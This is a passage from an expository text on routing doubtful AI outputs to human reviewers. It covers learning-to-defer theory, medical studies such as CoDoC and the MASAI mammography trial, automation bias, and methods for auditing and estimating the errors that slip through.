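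Larger panels do not remove the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Results were better in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), where four models from different families never all agreed on a wrong answer to any of 530 mathematics problems, but did on six of 198 difficult science questions. Two of those six were grading mistakes. In one of the others, all four models identified the right chemical product but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure, so a system that accepted unanimous answers would have missed the error.

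## Sending doubtful outputs to a person

A person who receives a doubtful output may either decide the case afresh or verify the model's answer. Suppose a model gives the total on a receipt as $74 but has a low score for the first digit. To decide afresh, a clerk reads the receipt without seeing the model's total and types in the amount. To verify, the clerk looks at "$74" next to the image and confirms or corrects it. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, call the first arrangement delegation. Verifying is a form of what they call assistance, where the person sees the model's output before deciding. They describe assistance as by far the more popular arrangement. People also verify when they respond to approval prompts for AI agents.

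The number of errors left after verification depends partly on how many answers the model got wrong, while the number left by a person who decides each case afresh depends on that person's own error rate. In the earlier example, a reviewer verifying 200 routed answers reduced the errors from 70 to 16. A person who decided the same 200 cases afresh and got 8% of them wrong would also leave 16. If the model had got only 20 answers wrong, the same verifier would leave about 7 errors, and if it had got 140 wrong, about 29. The person deciding afresh would leave 16 in both cases. Verifying therefore suits batches in which most answers are right, as long as seeing the answer doesn't make the reviewer less careful.

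### Learning to defer

The theory of when to hand a decision to a person is called learning to defer. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace it to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues and a 2020 paper by Mozannar and Sontag. The system hands over case *x* when

P(person is right | *x*) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | *x*)

A threshold on the model's confidence does not account for how well the human expert who takes over would perform. Learning to defer usually models that performance, as *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes. The table compares the two rules on four invented X-ray cases, with a confidence threshold of 80%.

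| Case | Model's chance of being right | Person's chance | Threshold rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, ordinary scan | 97% | 95% | Accept | Accept |
| Implant the model has rarely seen | 60% | 92% | Hand over | Hand over |
| Disease a specialist knows well | 85% | 96% | Accept | Hand over |
| Badly blurred scan | 58% | 52% | Hand over | Accept |

The blurred scan is hard for both the model and the specialist. Handing it to the specialist takes up their time and makes a right answer slightly less likely. But few clinics would want to act on an answer with a 58% chance of being right, so the sensible response is to take another scan. The basic rule only determines who answers, so an operator has to add a further option for cases where neither is likely to be right.

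The rule also leaves out the cost of the person's time. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, as assumed earlier to set a threshold, sending an output to a person lowers the expected cost only when the person's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than five percentage points.

Mozannar and Sontag found a way to train a model to follow the basic rule. They add "hand over" to the list of possible answers and train on cases for which they have both the right answer and the answer a person gave. The loss on each case is

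−log *p*(right answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log *p*("hand over")

Every case raises the probability of the right answer, and the cases that the person got right also raise the probability of "hand over". If, for a given kind of case, the person is right with probability *q* and the best answer is right with probability *a*, the loss is lowest when the model gives "hand over" a probability of *q*/(1 + *q*) and the best answer *a*/(1 + *q*). The denominators are the same, so "hand over" gets the higher probability exactly when *q* is larger than *a*. For the disease that the specialist knows well, "hand over" gets 0.49 and the best answer gets 0.43.

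This training requires access to the model and a person's answers to many cases. Later methods relax one of these requirements. Some learn when to defer to a person instead of using a finished model's answer. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a way to choose among several experts without any training. It uses conformal prediction, which is related to the conformal risk control described earlier.

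The problem is harder when the person has information the system can't see. Suppose a doctor has an earlier scan on file for half the patients and is right 98% of the time for those, but only 70% of the time for the rest. The system doesn't know which patients have an earlier scan, so it estimates the doctor's accuracy at 84% for everyone. If the model is right 85% of the time, the system never hands over a case, even though handing over just the patients with earlier scans would raise overall accuracy to 91.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove a general version of this. The part of the system that decides who answers must be calibrated well enough to find the cases where each party is better. It can't fully do this when the person relies on hidden information, which is often the reason for asking a person.

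### CoDoC

An early large test of deferral in medicine was CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), built mainly by researchers at Google and DeepMind. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022) describes the system, and *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023.

CoDoC is an add-on for diagnostic models that can't be retrained for legal or commercial reasons. Its only input for a new case is the model's score for how likely the disease is. It is fitted to a set of past cases, each with the score, the clinician's opinion and the result of a definitive test. From these it estimates how much better or worse the clinician does than the model at each score, and it sends the clinician cases with scores in the range where the clinician does better. When the set is small,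 many ranges fit it equally well, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. The smoothing made almost no difference on large sets, but with fewer than 1,000 cases it gave better results on new patients than a plain search for the best thresholds.

The main test used mammograms (breast X-rays) from 25,856 women screened in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two people read each mammogram and a third may make the final decision, while in the US one person usually reads each mammogram. The researchers also used two sets of US mammograms, and the table below includes the one from a New York hospital. The tuberculosis data came from Dhaka, Bangladesh, where five commercial models and a group of radiologists had read chest X-rays to decide who needed a laboratory test.

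The table gives sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who were flagged) followed by specificity (the share of people without it who were cleared). The UK rows use settings chosen to raise specificity.

| Data and who takes over | Clinicians alone | Model alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, first reader | 62.7% / 92.8% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 64.4% / 96.5% |
| UK mammograms, full double reading | 67.6% / 96.1% | – | 68.3% / 96.9% |
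| New York mammograms, single reader | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis, third manufacturer | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis, fifth manufacturer | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

When CoDoC used double reading as its fallback, it found about as many cancers as double reading alone and cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The paper's summary reports that CoDoC also reduced false positives by 25%, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20%.

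The claim for a single reader is weaker. Dvijotham and colleagues write that CoDoC with one reader, who would see only 15% of cases, was more accurate than double reading. Its specificity was slightly higher, but its sensitivity was 64.4% against 67.6%, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. In their statistical tests, they allow a margin of five percentage points before counting a result as worse, which is wide for missed cancers. The New York result is also based on a test set with only about 30 cancers.

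CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the five tuberculosis models, without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. It brought no significant gain for the two best models. To test whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC choose up to ten separate ranges of scores and fit them to the test data, which should make any method look better than it is. Even then, it barely improved on the models alone. These two models also had doubtful cases, but the radiologists did not outperform them by enough in any range of scores to justify consulting a radiologist.

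All these results are retrospective. The researchers combined model scores with old readings by clinicians who had read every scan in the ordinary way, without knowing that a model might later send them only the difficult ones. Dvijotham and colleagues say that only prospective studies can measure the real gain.

Hospitals have since tried AI in live screening, though not always to decide which mammograms people read. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged for recall, a panel of senior readers reviewed her case.

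Other researchers no longer assume that a reader's accuracy stays the same. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, which raises false alarms from about 173 to 283 per 1,000 healthy women. Whether a system should hand over a case may therefore depend on the time of day. Their method uses the reader's recent record as an extra input. It beat ordinary learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts in these tests were simulated. In practice, the record covers only cases that the system handed over and somebody later verified. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses the same problem for language models, with a system that learns from late and partial feedback while reviewers have limited capacity.

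### Should the reviewer see the model's answer?

CoDoC's figures rest on the assumption that people work the same way whether or not a model has handed them the case. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 198 online participants, who judged whether an animal was present in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. This can be hard when the animal is distant or camouflaged. In earlier data, individual volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. The researchers set the model to defer on 1% of images.

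Each participant judged 80 of these deferred images. Some images came with the model's answer, some with a note that the model had deferred, some with both, and some with neither.

| Accuracy on deferred images | No note about deferral | Note that the model deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Model's answer shown | about 56.5% | about 59% |

(The paper gives the first row directly, and the second follows from its averages.) The note helped by about three percentage points, perhaps because people concentrated harder on images they expected to be difficult. Showing the answer hurt by about two percentage points.

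Overall accuracy was also far below the 96.1% that volunteers had achieved on ordinary images. Part of the drop is by design, since the researchers chose images so that the model was wrong on exactly half. But the images that were hard for the model were also hard for the participants. Without seeing the model's answer, they were right on 66.3% of the images it got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, no better than tossing a coin. An operator who estimates the benefit of deferral from reviewers' average accuracy will greatly overestimate it.

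Showing people the model's answer raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the answer was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Bondi and colleagues attribute the difference to people already agreeing with most of the model's right answers, so that seeing those changed few minds, while more people disagreed with its wrong answers and could be swayed by them. People also followed the model more when they were less sure of themselves.

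Whether showing the answer helps overall therefore depends on how many of the routed answers are wrong. Showing it gains 5.1 points when the answer is right and loses 8.7 when it is wrong, so it does net harm only when more than about 37% of the answers are wrong. In this experiment 50% were wrong, and in the earlier example with 200 routed answers 35% were, which is close to break-even. These exact effects are unlikely to hold elsewhere, but an operator can run the same comparison on its own queue. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the overall pattern to hold for every dataset or level of expertise, and when two wildlife experts took the same test, the note helped both but the other effects differed.

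### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't tell whether an answer is right should be able to leave the case undecided. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that access to AI advice almost eliminates people's use of this option. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. Participants could always decline to answer.

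In the first experiment, people without AI withheld an answer to 36% of the questions, and people who could consult a model withheld 6%. A replication found 44% and 3%. Across the later experiments, in the groups with no money at stake, 27.5% of answers were right without AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

The researchers had chosen questions that their model nearly always got wrong, so the figures show how people respond to bad advice, not how AI advice affects accuracy in general. People with access to AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have missed questions that they would have got right alone. Valerio Capraro told IBM Think that this looked less like weighing a second opinion than like "outsourcing the judgment altogether". The paper had not been peer reviewed at the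 time.

This is a strong case of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny. One remedy is to hold people accountable for mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this by paying people 10 cents for a right answer and taking away 10 cents for a wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. The table shows results from the experiment that reminded people of the payment with every question. It omits wrong answers, which make up the remainder.

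| Condition | Withheld | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Payment made people consult the AI less and improved their accuracy when they had it, but most of the effect remained. With AI and payment, the average participant lost about 36 cents over the six questions and would have lost nothing by declining all six. These stakes were smaller than those a radiologist or an accountant faces.

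These participants also had no warning that the model found the questions hard. A reviewer in a routing scheme knows that every case in the queue is doubtful, and the note in the Serengeti experiment suggests that this helps somewhat. But neither experiment shows whether such a warning would get people who see the model's answer to say "I don't know" again. If it doesn't, they will rarely choose that option, even in cases like the blurred scan that require it.

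### Rare errors and planted errors

People searching images for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Cancers are rare in breast screening. Only 1.6% of the women in CoDoC's UK data had one, and the first reader flagged 62.7% of those cancers. Rarity can't explain all the misses, because some of the cancers were probably invisible, or not yet there, when the women had their X-rays.

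Routing works against this effect by concentrating errors. In the earlier example, 35% of the routed answers were wrong, so the reviewer found errors often. In an audit sample of the accepted answers, only about one answer in 27 would be wrong. If the reviewer caught only 60% of those errors, the audit would estimate selective risk at 2.25% instead of the true 3.75%. The problem grows as models improve and errors become rarer.

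An operator can plant answers that it knows to be wrong among the real ones. This makes errors more frequent, which should keep reviewers alert, and it lets the operator estimate what share of errors they catch. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. Narrowing the interval to five points either side of the estimate takes more than 300 planted errors.

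Planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. Mou and colleagues examined the records of people who had labelled small photographs for a public dataset, with attention checks to catch careless work. Nine people passed the checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. The checks were presumably too easy to reveal the decline. This finding concerns how to measure attention and doesn't show how much planted errors improve it.

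### Judging first and showing evidence

Another remedy for automation bias is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the model's answer. The system can then compare the two answers and send disagreements for a second look. In the Serengeti experiment, people did better with the model's answer hidden, which supports the first step.

The comparison catches a model's error only if the person doesn't make the same one. If the model were wrong on 50 of 100 images like those in the Serengeti test, a person as accurate as the participants, judging alone, would disagree with it on about 42 images, including 25 of its 50 errors. On the other 25, the person would make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

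Judging before seeing the model's answer may also make people too attached to their own view. *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance* compares giving radiologists a model's reading of an ultrasound scan after they have made a diagnosis with giving it to them together with the images. According to the paper, showing the reading with the images should change more decisions if the radiologist trusts the system. This helps when the model is right but can introduce errors when it is wrong. Routed outputs are wrong more often than most, so the case for judging first is stronger for them.

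A person who sees the AI's answer alongside their own won't always choose the better one. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues which found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were more likely in decision-making tasks and when the AI was better than the person.

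Judging first is also impractical for long outputs. A clerk can read the total from a receipt, but nobody would write a second 30-page report to check the first. The reviewer has to verify the model's report instead, and the best aid is probably evidence that makes each claim quick to check, such as a link to the source or a box around the relevant part of an image. The film experiments did not test such aids.

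Confidence scores are easier to add, but studies of them have had odd results. Nalisnick and colleagues cite one study in which people tended to do better when the scores were overconfident or underconfident, and another in which scores helped equally whether or not they were calibrated. One explanation is that people have information the model lacks. A score that is accurate on average can then mislead someone who has good reason to doubt the answer, so the score would also have to be calibrated against the person's own confidence.

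Evidence attached to an answer also covers only what the model included. A box around the first digit lets the clerk see at once that the 7 is really a 1. But if the model skipped ten of the fifty receipts, every figure in its total may still be boxed correctly, and the clerk will find the omission only by comparing the total with a list of all fifty.

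## How many errors still get through

Errors that nobody notices leave no record, so an operator has to estimate how many there are. One way is to run the system on a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers. Another is to check a random sample of the outputs that were released without review. The third is to wait for later events to expose mistakes, as when a customer disputes a bill or a patient whose scan was read as clear turns out to have cancer.

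### Counting errors that nobody noticed

A benchmark gives an exact count of errors, as in Li's test on clinical trials, because every question has a known answer. But the count applies only to those questions, which may be harder or tidier than ordinary work, and it depends on the answer key being right. Most benchmarks also leave out the reviewer, so they measure escaped errors but not undetected ones.

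An operator can estimate the errors in its own work by auditing a random sample of accepted answers. Suppose the system accepts 10,000 answers in a month, and an auditor checks 400 of them at random and finds 15 wrong. The estimated selective risk is 3.75%, or 375 escaped errors. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2.1% to 6.1%, or 210 to 610 errors. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many checks.

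The operator can get more from the same work by checking more of the answers that scored just above the threshold, where errors are likelier. Each error then has to count in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

estimated escaped errors = Σ 1/*π*ᵢ over the errors found

where *π*ᵢ is the chance that answer *i* entered the sample. Say 2,000 of the accepted answers scored just above the threshold, and the auditor checks a tenth of them and finds 16 errors. Of the other 8,000, the auditor checks one in 40 and finds 5. The estimate is 16 × 10 + 5 × 40 = 360 errors. Treating the 400 checks as a simple random sample would give 525. Every accepted answer needs some chance of selection, including the most confident, or the audit will never find the confident errors that the routing signal missed.

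A second person has to recheck a sample of the reviewed answers, preferably without seeing the first reviewer's decisions, to measure how many errors that reviewer missed or introduced. An audit of the accepted answers doesn't cover these errors.

Auditors miss errors too. If two people check the same answers independently, the overlap between the errors they find gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. Suppose the first person finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 12 are the same. The second found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%, so the 15 are probably about 60% of the total, which makes the total about 25. Together they found 23, which leaves about 2. The estimate is too low when there are errors that neither person can detect. If there were another 15 of these, the estimate would still be 25. Two language models would be a poor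 choice of auditors because they share so many mistakes.

Later events can reveal errors that every checker missed, but only some of them, and only after a delay. For example, a customer is more likely to dispute an overcharge than an undercharge. Later events can also suggest an error where there was none. A cancer that appears a year after a scan may not have been there when the radiologist looked.

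### Answers marked reliable

In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read a question and another model's answer and estimate the probability that the answer is right. It doesn't need the answering model's token probabilities or internal activity, so it works on commercial models that hide both. They trained it on 32,419 answers from seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. On new questions, its AUROC was 0.863 for models whose answers it had trained on and 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra, which came out later.

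In one test, the researchers sorted 1,930 answers to questions that mostly required quantitative reasoning. The answering models had got 56% of them wrong, or about 1,087. Pinocchio marked 571 answers as reliable, and 27 of those were wrong. There are three ways to express this result:

- 27 of 571 accepted answers were wrong, a selective risk of 4.7%
- 27 of about 1,087 errors escaped, or 2.5%
- 27 of all 1,930 answers were escaped errors, or 1.4%

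For someone who receives an accepted answer, the relevant figure is the 4.7% error rate, which has a confidence interval of roughly 3% to 7%. The other two figures look better but measure different things. In a second test, on 1,006 answers to medical and scientific questions, Hayes and colleagues report that 26 of the 454 errors (5.7%) were among the high-confidence answers. The figure comparable to 4.7% is the share of high-confidence answers that were wrong, which was 7.7%.

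Both tests may also overstate how well the method works. The nine benchmarks in the quantitative test supply only 905 answers to the paper's main held-out test set, so more than half of the 1,930 answers must have come from elsewhere, possibly from questions used in training. Results on the held-out set are weaker: for three answering models, 10% to 12% of the answers in the most reliable tier were wrong, and keeping errors to 5% meant accepting only 14% to 21% of answers. Pinocchio is also normally told which benchmark a question comes from and which model answered it. An ordinary user's question has no benchmark label, and without both labels Pinocchio's AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.813.

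### Catching more errors by accepting fewer cases

A system can catch a larger share of errors just by sending more cases to review. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested several routing methods on European Court of Human Rights cases. The task was to predict from the facts whether the Court had found a violation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each read 200 cases, half of them violations, and gave each case a probability and each paragraph a score.

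One system used the model's probability for the whole case. The other combined the paragraph scores with formulas that treat each paragraph as a separate piece of evidence. Each system then used a conformal method to list the plausible verdicts. If only one verdict was plausible, the system decided the case automatically, and if both were, it sent the case to review.

Fusing the scores raised the share of errors caught from about 68% to 87%, but it also cut the share of cases decided automatically from 51% to 21% with Claude and from 59% to 22% with GPT-5.5. The table uses Saka's figures, per 1,000 cases, to show how much of the gain comes from the extra review. It assumes the operator kept the simpler system and sent randomly chosen accepted cases to review until that system decided as few cases automatically as the fused one.

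| System | Decided automatically | Wrong among those | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, whole-case probability | 506 | 73 (14%) | 68.5% |
| The same, with random extra review | 215 | 31 (14%) | 86.6% |
| Claude, fused scores | 215 | 47 (22%) | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.5, whole-case probability | 593 | 73 (12%) | 67.8% |
| The same, with random extra review | 216 | 27 (12%) | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.5, fused scores | 216 | 43 (20%) | 87.2% |

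The gain from fusion disappears at equal coverage. Sending extra cases to review at random would catch about the same share of errors and let fewer through, even though it uses no information about which cases are doubtful. The share of errors caught is misleading here because the two systems make different numbers of errors. The figures imply that Claude's whole-case probability pointed to the wrong verdict in about 23% of cases and the fused score in about 35%, so more errors remain with fusion even after 87% of them are caught. With only 200 cases, the exact differences are uncertain, but the results show no sign that fusion made the accepted decisions safer.

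In a later version of the system, Saka dropped one of the fusion formulas, corrected the scores, and set a separate threshold for each verdict using an upper bound on the error rate. The test used 1,000 cases in their natural proportions, apparently with scores from a simple word-frequency model, since the language models had processed only 200. With a target of 95% accuracy, the tuned system decided 14% of cases and got 96.8% of those right, while the untuned version decided 29% and got 85.9% right. If the untuned version had sent randomly chosen cases to review until it decided only 14%, about 18 errors per 1,000 cases would still have escaped. The tuned system let through 5, so deciding fewer cases doesn't explain most of its gain in accuracy.

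The untuned version's accuracy of 85.9% was easy to beat, though. The Court had found a violation in 89.8% of these cases, so always predicting a violation would have been more accurate. Among cases that ended without a violation, the tuned system's error rate exceeded the limit in 46% of the random splits of the data. There were only about 100 such cases, and by the formula given earlier, even 50 cases with no errors can only rule out an error rate above about 6%.

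### Deferring doubtful medical notes

The routing rule in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) does beat random review. The researchers trained a classifier to sort notes about bone and joint complaints, written in English, Hindi or Punjabi, into six categories such as spinal or hip disorders. The system accepts a category only if the note passes three checks:

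1. The classifier's confidence is at least 60%.
2. The symptoms in the note support the category, according to a dictionary of terms in the three languages.
3. The note shows no sign of a language problem, such as the wrong script for its stated language.

The classifier was right on 71.5% of 5,000 notes it had not trained on, so accepting them all would let through about 1,425 errors. With the checks, the system accepted 72.3% of the notes, or 3,615, and 84.4% of those were right. About 564 errors still got through, 60% fewer than without the checks. Deferring the same number of notes at random would have let through about 1,030.

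The classifier had assigned the wrong category to most of the notes that the system deferred, about 861 of 1,385, so the checks were useful for choosing which notes to send to a reviewer. But nearly 16% of the accepted categories were also wrong, which is too many to go without review if they affect treatment. The classifier's macro-F1, which gives each category equal weight, was 0.88 in the main test with natural proportions but 0.65 on these notes, which Ali and colleagues describe as a random selection. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so the results on these 1,425 notes may not be typical of the classifier.

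### Adding the reviewer's mistakes

No one reviewed the routed outputs in any of these three tests. Saka counts an error as caught once the case goes to review. Ali and colleagues leave a trial with clinicians to future work. Hayes and colleagues compare their system with a junior analyst and a medical resident, but they assume that the analyst is right 75% of the time and the resident 90%. Some of the cascades described earlier rest on the stronger assumption that the person is always right.

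The table shows what would happen if each queue went to the reviewer from the earlier example, who corrects 80% of wrong answers and makes about 1.5% of right ones wrong. The figures for escaped errors come from the tests, and the next two columns are hypothetical.

| Test | Escaped | Missed by the reviewer | Introduced by the reviewer | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio, 1,930 quantitative answers | 27 | 212 | 5 | 244 |
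| Legal cases, tuned system, per 1,000 | 5 | 26 | 11 | 42 |
| Orthopaedic notes, 5,000 | 564 | 172 | 8 | 744 |

In two of the three tests, most of the remaining errors would be made by the human reviewer. The legal system's escaped-error rate of 0.5% would become a final error rate of about 4%, because a person reviews 86% of the cases and would get some of the hard ones wrong. A better reviewer would reduce that rate more than lowering the threshold's error limit further, which would hardly help. For the orthopaedic notes, most of the remaining errors would be escaped errors, so a stricter threshold might help more.

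Evidence from real reviewers is scarcer. The Serengeti experiment covered only deferred images, and CoDoC relied on old readings. A large breast screening trial did observe radiologists at work, while a risk score determined how many of them read each mammogram.

### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to screening with AI support or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how screening worked in the AI group.

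A commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each of the 3,800 (7.2%) that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score before they started. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to display the marks only after reading the images themselves. They were also told to call back women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

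The researchers counted errors in two ways. When radiologists called a woman back, biopsies and other tests showed whether she had cancer. If they cleared her, the researchers waited to see whether she developed an interval cancer, which is a cancer diagnosed before the next scheduled screening or within two years of a woman's last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table combines them with the earlier paper's figures and the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

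| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it). The number of false alarms was almost the same. The evidence is strong because women were randomly assigned to have AI support or not, and the radiologists were doing their normal work with real patients.

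The result for interval cancers is less certain. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did so, but it did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptions, not as statistical tests.

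Sensitivity in the table is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. For the AI group, this is 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%. This measure counts every interval cancer as a miss, including those that grew after the scan, and omits any cancer that was present at the scan but still undiagnosed when follow-up ended.

The trial gives an idea of how many such cancers there were. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 420 in the AI group and only 355 in the other, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. The missing 65 or so were probably mostly slow-growing cancers that radiologists would find at a later screening, or that would never have caused harm. If the standard group also had 420 cancers, double reading found 62% of them rather than 73.8%. Even two years of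 careful follow-up can therefore leave many misses undetected.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from Germany's programme, where screening with two readers detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Even sending every case to two people doesn't bring undetected errors close to zero.

### Why MASAI is not unreviewed acceptance

A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, and the AI's risk score decided only whether a second radiologist would read it too. In selective prediction terms, coverage was zero, because the AI decided no cases on its own. The results therefore don't show what would happen if a system cleared low-risk women without a radiologist.

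They also do not show how much of the benefit came from routing. A second reading for the riskiest 7% cannot by itself explain why the AI group did better than a group in which every mammogram was read twice. The score and the marks must also have helped radiologists see more or decide better. Hernström and colleagues intended this, expecting a high score to make readers more alert and a low one to make them less likely to raise a false alarm. In the Serengeti experiment, there was a smaller effect of the same kind when people saw a note that the model had deferred.

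The radiologists called back only 38.9% of the women in the highest risk category, despite the instruction to call back all but the obvious false alarms. Automatically calling back all 655 of these women would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 in the whole group. Some of the program's marks were presumably wrong, and the radiologists had to reject them to keep false alarms down.

Results from other screening programmes depend just as much on what the software does. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two other prospective studies. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD, software plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. In South Korea's AI-STREAM, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, software support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women. The review averages the effect across the three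 studies but advises against using the result because the studies addressed different questions.

ScreenTrustCAD also reported that software alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04). But radiologists still read every mammogram, so this result estimates how many cancers the software would have found without them and doesn't measure a programme in which some women's images go unread by a radiologist.

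### Leaving mammograms unread

The evidence on leaving mammograms unread by radiologists comes from past cases. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 simulation in which Dembrower and colleagues assigned low-scoring Swedish mammograms to a "no radiologist" stream. They concluded that software could clear many women without missing any cancer that radiologists would have found. The simulation used radiologists' findings as the reference standard, so it couldn't measure how many cancers both the software and the radiologists missed.

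Including interval cancers changes the count considerably. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined 13,896 mammograms, including those of 1,254 women with cancer, and calculated what would happen if nobody read the ones with scores from 1 to 5. This would reduce the reading by 54%. The unread mammograms would include 15 of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening (1.6%) and 74 of the 305 interval cancers (24.3%).

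The software would clear 89 women who had cancer or soon developed it, but only 15 of them count as misses when judged against the radiologists, who had cleared the other 74 too. Leaving those 74 women's mammograms unread would not have made them worse off, but it would have removed any chance that a more careful reading, or better software support, might find some of the cancers. The sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so these counts don't measure the risk for a woman with a low score.

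A programme that stopped reading low-risk mammograms would therefore need to audit a sample of them, or wait up to two years for interval cancers to reveal a problem. The sample would have to be large, because even if the auditors found no cancers, they would need about 3,000 mammograms to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 contain one. The auditors would also probably overlook some cancers because they would be so rare in the sample (the prevalence effect), which would make the unread group look safer than it was.

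## What review costs and how much can go unreviewed

An operator who knows how often accepted answers are right, and how often reviewed ones are, can work out how reliable the whole system is. Let *c* be coverage, *a* the share of accepted answers that are right, and *h* the share of reviewed answers that are right after review. The share of all answers that end up right is

*R* = *c* · *a* + (1 − *c*) · *h*

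and the average cost per answer is

*C* = cost of running the model + (1 − *c*) · cost of a review

*READY or Not* uses both formulas to compare AI agents. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, coverage was 80%, 96.25% of the accepted answers were right, and 92% of the reviewed answers were right after review, so *R* is 95.4%. If the model costs 10 cents per answer and a review costs $5, each answer costs $1.10 on average, including $1.00 for review.

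Both *a* and *h* change when the threshold moves. A stricter threshold adds easier cases to those the reviewer sees, so *h* usually rises. The reviewer in the example gets 92% right on the 200 most doubtful answers but would get 96.6% right on all 1,000.

### Lower error rates need more review

Suppose the model gets 10% of its answers wrong and the reviewer is perfect, so only escaped errors remain. If the operator picks answers for review at random, cutting errors to 1% of all output requires reviewing 90% of it. Picking them with a good signal requires much less review. The table uses an invented curve in which escaped errors make up 10% × *c*^5.4 of all output at coverage *c*, which matches the earlier example of 3% at 80% coverage. The last column shows the cost per additional error removed, compared with the row above, at $5 per review.

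| Errors allowed, as a share of all output | Coverage, random review | Coverage, with the signal | Cost of each further error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | – |
| 3% | 30% | 80% | $14 |
| 1% | 10% | 65% | $37 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 43% | $126 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 28% | about $820 |

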